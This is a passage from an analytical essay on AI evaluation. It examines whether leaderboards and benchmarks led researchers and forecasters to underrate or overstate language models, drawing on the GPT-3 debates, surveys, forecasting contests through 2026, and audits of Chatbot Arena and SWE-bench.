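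His expectation about fine-tuning was wrong for most users, who now tell a model what they want instead of preparing a dataset for each task. It held for training, since developers fine-tune chatbots heavily, but they do it to make one model follow instructions of every kind.

His verdict on GPT-3 had only a little to do with whether it set benchmark records. His SuperGLUE remark relied on that standard, and his preference for fine-tuning partly did too, since a model fine-tuned for the task had the higher score. His main objections were that the method wasn't new and that the experiments didn't isolate what was interesting. A person could hold both objections and still have an accurate idea of what GPT-3 could do.

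### Gwern's contrary reading

Gwern set out his view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in May 2020 and kept updating. After reading GPT-3's output, including poems, jokes and programming tutorials that mostly worked, he thought the model differed in kind from GPT-2. He found it odd that this leap was "largely missed by the standard NLP benchmarks" (NLP stands for natural language processing). The usual test scores would not lead a reader to expect the creative writing. The results on learning from examples might, but only if the reader already thought such learning was important.

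He also granted the objection that GPT-3 didn't hold the record on every task, but argued that it was more useful to ask whether there was any way the approach might work than to look for ways it might not. He listed reasons why the model was worse than it needed to be, from an old design to poor prompts. He added that its arithmetic scores understated its ability because of how the software split numbers into pieces.

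His claim about benchmarks was too broad. The arithmetic and word-scrambling tests did detect something new. The standard passage-reading test did too when GPT-3 was compared with GPT-2, but comparing GPT-3 with the record score hid the change. He was right about poetry and programming, which no standard language benchmark of the time covered. He suggested that researchers work out how to measure such flexible abilities, perhaps with something like Chollet's ARC puzzles.

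Gwern and nostalgebraist agreed that the benchmark tables were the wrong way to show what these models were like, but they disagreed about what the tables left out. Gwern had the stronger argument, although he relied on samples he read for fun. People who read that way tend to remember the good ones, and his essay didn't report how often GPT-3 wrote something poor.

He wrote that the announcement "appears to have sunk almost without a trace". OpenAI published no blog post, few researchers showed interest, and the little public discussion was mostly dismissive. Public interest grew only after OpenAI let outsiders try the model. As late as 26 October 2020, 152 days after the paper, he could find no comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, which predated GPT-3. He took this as proof that rival laboratories did not believe in scale. It is some evidence of that,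 but training GPT-3 cost something like $5 million by his own estimate, and a laboratory that started in June might well have had nothing to show by October.

The research community also soon took notice. In December 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best-paper awards, which suggests that conferences could recognise more than record scores. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. The AI Index of March 2021 described GPT-3's behaviour as surprising and noted that GPT-2 had mostly lacked it. The same passage mentioned that GPT-3 had not beaten the record on the SuperGLUE benchmark,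 so the editors still compared models by score, but they also saw what was new.

Gwern's account therefore fits the first weeks better than the first year. A more ordinary explanation than prejudice for the quiet start is that almost nobody outside OpenAI could use the model.

### What people had predicted

According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, nobody had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do. One amateur forecaster came close on other points. They posted guesses about a future GPT-3 on 21 March 2019, about five weeks after GPT-2's announcement, and scored them when the GPT-3 paper appeared.

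The forecaster correctly guessed that GPT-3 would arrive in 2020 and have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. The guess of 400 gigabytes of training text was not far from the actual 570. The forecaster also expected GPT-3 to learn from pictures and generate them, which it didn't, and OpenAI to keep it secret until 2021. The only forecast about its ability was that it would translate and produce text and pictures at "70 per cent of human performance", which is too vague to score.

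A single forecaster may have been lucky, and a range from 100 billion to a trillion parameters is wide. Still, an outsider could guess the date and the size by extending a trend, but could say almost nothing about what a model of that size would do. Gwern did not foresee this either. He had thought the gains from scaling were starting to shrink, and was surprised that it had worked so well. At least in this case, people had no way to infer a model's abilities from its size, so those who missed what was coming were not necessarily looking at the wrong leaderboard.

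### Marcus and Davis's commonsense tests

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave the most negative verdict, in an August 2020 *Technology Review* article, "GPT-3: Bloviator". *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 tests behind their verdict. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests.

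Each test was the start of a short story for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 wrote that the table's owner cut the door in half with a table saw. By the testers' count, GPT-3 succeeded 71 times, failed 70 times and gave flawed answers 16 times.

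Marcus and Davis rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the tests to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every test that the game answered reasonably. They kept no record of how many they dropped, and the final set included near-duplicates. The failures show that GPT-3 could make absurd mistakes about everyday life, but not how often it would make them.

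The same selection makes the 71 successes more interesting, because they were reasonable answers to stories on which a version of the same model had already failed. Summers-Stay also ran most of the stories at two settings, one that always picks the likeliest next word and one that adds some randomness, and the verdict often changed between them. In the story with bleach in the juice, GPT-3 put the drinker in hospital at the first setting and had the drinker say it tasted fine at the second. As Gwern wrote in an essay, "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge, but not the absence." An evaluator who used the second answer to rule out an ability would have been wrong.

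Marcus and Davis judged GPT-3 by whether it understood the world, not by leaderboard records, and counted elementary blunders as evidence that it didn't. That standard is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, but poor for estimating the most it can do, because a system can make ridiculous mistakes in one area and be highly capable in another.

### ChatGPT and GPT-5

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Some prominent researchers were unimpressed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in January 2023 that its underlying techniques were not particularly innovative and that other labs had similar technology.

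LeCun was judging ChatGPT's originality, and he had a strong case. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and developers had been able to pay for close relatives of it for most of 2022. A trend measure would also have shown no great jump in ability on launch day. The big change was that anybody could now use that ability by typing a question. LeCun's remark didn't support a low estimate of what the model could do, though some people heard it as one, and a benchmark record would not have settled the matter either way.

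OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after two years of anticipation, and many users and commentators called it a disappointment. Some of the disappointment was unrelated to the model's ability. OpenAI withdrew an older model that many people were fond of, and a fault on launch day meant that questions often went to a weaker version of GPT-5.

GPT-5 set records, but by small margins. OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anyone who judged progress by the gain over the previous best score would have seen almost none.

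METR's measurements of task length, however, showed GPT-5 continuing the rapid growth of the previous year. In 2023, GPT-4 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person around five minutes. At the same success rate, o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, and GPT-5 could handle tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. Most of the improvement since GPT-4 had come in models with other names, so GPT-5's launch felt small to people who had followed each release and expected the number 5 to bring its own leap.

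Of the later releases, GPT-5 looks most like one that people misjudged by comparing it only with the best models already available, though its name and botched launch probably did more to cause the disappointment. That kind of comparison makes steady progress look like a standstill, however fast the underlying trend is.

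## Whether researchers underrated the models: papers, surveys and forecasts

The people who wrote at length about GPT-2 and GPT-3 were few and unusual, so their reactions can't show whether researchers in general underrated language models. Research papers, opinion surveys and scored forecasts cover many more people. The forecasts give the clearest evidence that people underestimated the models, but leaderboards are hard to blame for most of the error.

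### Underclaiming in research papers

Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE, thought language researchers had started to talk down their own field's results. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he called it "underclaiming" when research claims imply that current systems are less capable than they are. Unlike overclaiming, which usually exaggerates a researcher's own work, underclaiming often plays down someone else's.

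His clearest example is how researchers cited a good 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a short passage, and wrote a program that added a misleading sentence to each passage. People could still answer the questions, but the score of the best system in the study fell from 81 to 39. For years, researchers cited this result as if it applied to neural networks in general. Tal Linzen used it in a prize-winning 2020 paper to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". But the systems Jia and Liang tested were older than BERT and had none of the broad initial training on ordinary text that made BERT and its successors so much better. On the same altered passages, BERT scored 64 in 2018 and a model called XLNet scored 69 in 2019, with about half the errors of the best 2017 system. XLNet still lost 20 points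 to the misleading sentences, so the weakness was real, but the researchers who cited the 2017 result overstated it.

Bowman also checked the age of the models studied in papers that look for weaknesses. In a random sample of ten such papers from NAACL 2021, a major language conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, released in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. He repeated the check for a conference in late 2021 and found a gap of two years. These samples are small, but even two years was a long time in this field.

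Some delay is reasonable, because careful analysis is slow and researchers like to work on models whose behaviour others have already described. It becomes a problem when someone reading widely compares the successes of the newest models with the failures of much older ones. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa got 96% right.

Researchers also misread tests built from a model's own failures. To make such a test, people try questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. That model then scores zero on the test however good it is, and similar models will probably do badly too. Bowman points out that careful people disagree about the right answer to many language questions, so the same method could produce a test on which a competent person scores zero. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a low score on one doesn't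 measure a model's absolute ability. Other researchers cited such scores as evidence that language models ignore the word "not" or struggle with numbers.

Bowman's last example is a philosophical argument. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning is a relation between language and something outside language. Bowman accepts this for some definitions of "meaning". On those definitions, a translation program could have a detailed internal model of the world, use it to interpret every sentence, and still lack meaning because it had built that model from text. The argument therefore doesn't predict how well a text-only model will do at a text-only task, though some researchers cited it as if it did. One pair used it to motivate a new training technique, but their technique still trained the model on text alone, so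 the argument applied to it too.

Bowman proposes a rule of thumb that anyone who reports a model's failure on a test should say what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best current one, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. He deliberately offers no matching rule for successes, because developers try to preserve successes and fix failures in their next model, so old failures go out of date sooner.

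He concedes that hype is real and harmful. He calls a prominent 2018 paper's claim that machine translation had reached human parity a severe overstatement. But he thinks researchers overcorrect, and that this does practical harm. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to experts who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is racially biased. Researchers who underrate today's systems will also be badly prepared for stronger ones.

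Bowman shows that misleading claims got through peer review and into prominent papers, but not how common they were. A researcher can also cite an old result carelessly while having an accurate idea of what current models can do.

Bowman's examples also fit poorly with the case against leaderboards. They mostly concern out-of-date information, which has little to do with the breadth of a model's capabilities, and leaderboards were a good way to correct it. In 2021, the SuperGLUE leaderboard showed that DeBERTa had passed the human average. Under Bowman's own rule, authors should compare the model that failed with the state of the art.

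### What language researchers believed in 2022

Published claims are an imperfect guide to private opinion, so Michael, Holtzman, Bowman and eight colleagues surveyed researchers directly in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) covers 327 of the 480 people who finished the survey. These 327 had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and they made up about 5% of everyone who met that standard. Nearly three-quarters were academics, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association.

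| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure language understanding | 36% | 47% |

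The first row has the survey's largest gap between what respondents believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. Part of the gap comes from the method. Respondents guessed in bands of 20 percentage points, and the team counted each guess as the middle of its band, which pulls averages towards 50%, but that can't explain all of a 30-point gap. Enthusiasts for scale were evidently so visible that respondents overestimated how many there were.

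The 17% agreed that techniques already established in 2022, with any amount of data and computing power that might exist this century, would be enough for every important real-world problem. That is a strong claim, and a researcher could reject it and still think very highly of GPT-3, so the figure doesn't measure how many researchers understood what was coming. Later progress hasn't settled whether the claim is true, because developers have since added new training methods as well as scale.

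Most respondents agreed with some milder statements. About 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, and 73% thought AI automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Other answers look worse in hindsight. Half the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or word meaning, of the kind linguists design. Sixty-one per cent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science, which surprised Michael and colleagues because the most-cited systems of 2022 drew on hardly any of that work. Thirty per cent expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half within ten years.

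The idea that researchers trusted leaderboards too much is hard to reconcile with the 88% who thought the field paid too much attention to benchmark scores. They may have kept chasing records because reviewers wanted to see them, in which case the norm affected what researchers published more than what they believed.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two test video recognition and how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to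 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image recognition under tampering | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach about 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly bold, but it almost reached that level in 2022. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of being right. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that worked without this limit, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

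The MATH result also shows how much such a comparison can depend on luck. A single system, Google's Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

Minerva was also something of a specialist, because Google had further trained a general language model on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. In the contest's most famous miss, forecasters therefore failed to foresee the effect of tuning a model for one subject, which leaderboards reward. Overlooking general models would not make that mistake especially likely.

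The next year's results give more support to the idea that forecasters underrated breadth. Steinhardt had correctly predicted that MATH scores would rise through work aimed at mathematics and MMLU scores through general improvements in language models (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The new MATH record, 69.6%, came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. GPT-4 itself set the MMLU record, with five examples in its input and no fine-tuning. This time the MATH score fell within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, but they missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, did well on both benchmarks. So if any of these forecasters underrated general improvement, it was Hypermind's, who followed AI less closely than the others.

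A larger exercise in 2022 collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The organisers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks or contests: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

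### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Forecasters had ample warning by 2025, but most still expected too little progress. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. According to Todd, people would have done pretty well by assuming that anything a company leader promised within six months would take between six and 18.

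Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of his panel. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

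The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that a more optimistic group, surveyed a year later, gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance of anything like it by December 2027.

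Forecasts made in 2026 also went out of date quickly. In the spring, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. Their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The public's median forecast was three hours, which Todd notes AI had already reached by April. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions from mid-January. By early March, the prediction for METR's other measure, which uses a 50% success rate, already looked clearly too cautious.

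Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or total economic output by now, and Todd thinks his own prediction for AI companies' revenue in 2026 may prove too high. His essay isn't a neutral sample of forecasts, because he chose which ones to discuss and had argued publicly for fast progress. But the panels and surveys he draws on recorded their predictions in advance, and the errors in mathematics are too large to be explained by his choice of forecasts.

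The best counter-evidence is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scored predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median predictions for the end of 2025 were quite good.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
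| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, which Todd's panel got badly wrong despite having several more months of information. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. So benchmark scores could be predicted, and people who took rapid progress seriously predicted them fairly well.

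The same group did worse on questions about what AI would do outside the tests. They predicted about half the revenue the three companies ended up with. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many argued, probably correctly, that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, but they also doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

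This pattern is the best support in the forecasting record for the claim that scores leave something out. A person could predict most of the scores well and still underestimate how useful the models would be, both to customers and to someone with harmful aims. The evidence is not conclusive, because revenue also depends on prices and salesmanship, and the starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. Epoch AI redid the calculation with a newer figure and a tripling of revenue, and got $19.2 billion, which was still far too low. A risk rating is a company's decision, and some forecasters thought OpenAI would be reluctant to raise it. Similarly, some expected companies to avoid reporting high scores in hacking, which affected the forecasts for Cybench.

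### Competing explanations

AI experts' forecasts were closer to the actual outcomes than those of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and closer than those of both superforecasters and the public in Todd's comparison. This is evidence against leaderboard norms being the main reason people underrated the models, because researchers trained in those norms should then have done worse than outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes the panel that Todd joined, and reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of its computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Economists don't have to satisfy reviewers at machine learning conferences, so this similarity is hard to explain if those reviewers are the source of the bias. However, experts also know more about AI, which could have outweighed a bias and so hidden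 it.

The 2022 survey supports the same conclusion. People who thought the field cared too much about benchmarks tended also to think it cared too much about scale. If faith in leaderboards had led people to dismiss general models, we would expect the opposite pattern. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, since a person can want less money spent on large models without underrating them.

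Bowman blames fatigue with hype. He argues that high benchmark scores had so often led to disappointing systems that it was rational to treat each new score with suspicion. If he is right, leaderboards contributed to the underrating by making earlier systems look too good. To distinguish this explanation from the neglect of breadth, someone could check whether scepticism rose after well-known disappointments, and whether it was strongest among researchers who had lived through them. In the 2022 survey, a fifth of respondents had first published before 2009, but no answer correlated strongly with membership in any demographic group, so seniority probably made at most a modest difference.

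Theories of meaning influenced some opinions. Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language were less likely to say that the field focused too much on scale (correlation −0.35) or that progress would require explicit linguistic structure (−0.38). Agreement that a model could understand language rose from 51% to 67% when the statement described models that learn from images and other data as well as text. An argument like Bender and Koller's, unlike a preference for record scores, would produce this difference.

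It is less clear that such theories made anyone expect poor performance. A researcher can agree with Bender and Koller and still expect a model to translate flawlessly. A survey could settle this by asking people what they think about meaning and then having them predict models' scores. In a Fortune (2026) excerpt from his book, the journalist Robert Wright describes how language models came to represent the meanings of words without being given anything like a dictionary. Bender and Koller could answer that they meant a different kind of meaning, so later models don't settle the question.

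The cost of large models explains part of the lag that Bowman found. Few academics could afford to train anything like GPT-3, and people study the models they can get. But cost doesn't explain why five of his ten papers looked only at BERT, because researchers could have run most of the same analyses on newer models of similar design, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with little or no change. Cost may also have caused resentment. In the 2022 survey, respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think that private firms had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43) and to worry about the carbon footprint of training (0.38). Michael and colleagues suggest that some of the hostility to industry comes from unease about expensive research that mainly companies can do. These are complaints about priorities, and people who make them may still judge the models' abilities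 accurately. If cost led researchers to underrate the models, those with cheap access to the newest ones should rate them more highly than equally expert colleagues without it.

The simplest explanation for the forecasting errors is that people are bad at predicting exponential growth. Todd traces many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster pace of progress that began in 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament likewise failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

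The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology is not enough to explain why they underestimated AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the amount actually captured. Perhaps people expect every technology to progress at a middling rate, which was too slow for AI and too fast for hydrogen. If so, they would have underestimated AI even if nobody had published a leaderboard.

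Company leaders could see models that the public couldn't, so even outsiders who interpreted every benchmark correctly were working from older information. One participant in the 2022 forecasts, commenting on Steinhardt's results, said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before its release.

A forecast can also be wrong because of the question's rules. Within weeks of the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH, but the contest didn't count systems with access to a calculator. A forecast of 84% for that summer would have been wrong under the rules, even though it was close to what the model could do.

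To isolate the effect of leaderboard norms, an experiment could randomly assign researchers to see one of two reports on the same new model. One report would give the model's distance from the record on each task, and the other would compare its scores on all the tasks with those of individual earlier models. Everyone would then predict how the model would do on tasks that neither report mentioned. If people who saw only the distances predicted lower scores, the format would be the cause, since random assignment would have made the two groups otherwise similar. The forecasting contests can't provide this evidence because they mostly had people predict the best score on one benchmark at a time. They captured breadth only where a single benchmark, such as MMLU, covered many subjects.

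## The opposite complaint: leaderboards that overstate ability

Most published critics of leaderboards think scores make AI systems look better than they are. They have a lot of evidence, including audits of well-known benchmarks and a few controlled experiments.

### Tests that stand for general ability

Raji and colleagues (2021) make the broadest objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They criticise treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI. Their title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. He walks through a series of oddly chosen rooms until he opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

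ImageNet and GLUE are finite collections that people put together for practical reasons. The ImageNet contest used 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which were dog breeds. GLUE's organisers chose its tasks without first working out which abilities make up language understanding. A high score on either benchmark is decent evidence that a model will do well on more items of the same kind, but some researchers took it as a sign of general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that this broader claim lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures.

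A bigger benchmark wouldn't solve the problem. General ability includes tasks that nobody has listed yet, so there is no complete list from which to draw a fair sample. For any finite benchmark, somebody could also write a program that stores the answers, scores 100% and can do nothing else.

Raji and colleagues want researchers to use benchmarks for narrower purposes and to rely more on other methods, such as tests of specific behaviours, audits and close analysis of errors. These methods work best when somebody can say what the system is for, which is difficult with a general-purpose chatbot.

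### What a ranking leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use an idea from economics to make a more practical complaint. They imagine the leaderboard as a customer who values a model only for its rank, and compare this customer with the people who use the model. Users want accuracy, but they also care about cost, speed, fairness and how well the model handles unfamiliar input, so a model can top a leaderboard and be worthless to most of them. GPT-3, for example, set records on several few-shot tasks in 2020, but it was too large for most researchers to reproduce and OpenAI restricted access to it.

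The imaginary customer also gives no credit for an improvement that leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose a simple method is 78% accurate on some task, an older neural network 81% and the record holder 92%. Many users would want a small, cheap model with 85% accuracy, but researchers have little reason to build one if only the top places count. This also supports the complaint that leaderboards hide breadth, because a generalist model that came second on every task would get as little credit as the small model.

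A ranking also depends on who supplies the questions. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads anonymous answers from two models and votes for the better one. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues analysed 135,634 of these votes, cast between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, and the order of the models changed from topic to topic. More than 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner for 79% of them even though the answers often hardly differed.

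Researchers may not give rankings much attention. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight, of whom five had known little or nothing about language-model leaderboards and seven chose models mainly on other people's recommendations. Seven also wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to use, much as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had proposed.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

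P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using records of about two million votes on 243 models. It found that a few companies privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and were free to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

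Every rating depends partly on luck, because it depends on who happened to vote. A company that publishes the highest of N ratings will therefore tend to publish a lucky one:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the estimated rating of version k. The inequality holds even if all the versions are equally good.

How much this matters is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and they say that even this disappears as new votes come in.

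Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by submitting two identical copies of a small model to LMArena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, but margins that wide also leave room to exploit luck. They were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good versions would on average be rated about 20 points too high. That is enough to gain a few places until new votes correct the rating.

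Versions that really differ can produce a more lasting gain. Two candidates for a larger Cohere model received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them, though these ratings were also uncertain. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model. Such a gain shows that the site's voters prefer the model, which may or may not be better at anything else.

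To see whether such gains carry over, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, and on the multi-subject exam MMLU. For ArenaHard, they measured how often another AI model preferred the copy's answers to those of a small Llama model.

| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
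|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena points out that ArenaHard isn't the live site and uses no human votes. That limits what we can conclude about the Arena, but the experiment still shows that a developer can greatly raise a score without any sign of broader improvement.

Llama 4 became the best-known case. Meta advertised a rating of 1,417 for its Maverick model, but attributed it to an "experimental chat version" in the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. When LMArena tested the version Meta released, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. Presentation had also helped the experimental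 version, which dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

The 1,417 rating may have accurately recorded what voters liked, but readers naturally attributed it to a different model. LMArena later tightened its rules. It still allows private testing, but it said it would mark a rating as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

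### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available. Constantly adding new questions does not fully prevent contamination, because some questions recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts they had from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company that kept one month's prompts would have some of the next month's test.

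SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, has the same problem. Its tasks come from open-source projects, so the original fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce original material from at least some tasks. A model that remembers a fix can pass the task without being able to work out the fix itself.

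The same audit also found many errors that understate ability. OpenAI examined 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Memorisation can make this worse, because if a test requires some arbitrary detail of the original repair, a model that has memorised the repair will pass, while one that solves the problem differently may fail.

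OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, so at least part of its score is hard to interpret.

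### From scores to useful work

An accurate score can still mislead someone who wants to know how useful a model is. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and a set of human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for this strictness. The scaled approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. Roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests would have been rejected.

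The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. It thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the complaints about style and code quality. Although the benchmark overstated how useful their first drafts were, the models might have done better with some help than the maintainers' verdicts suggest.

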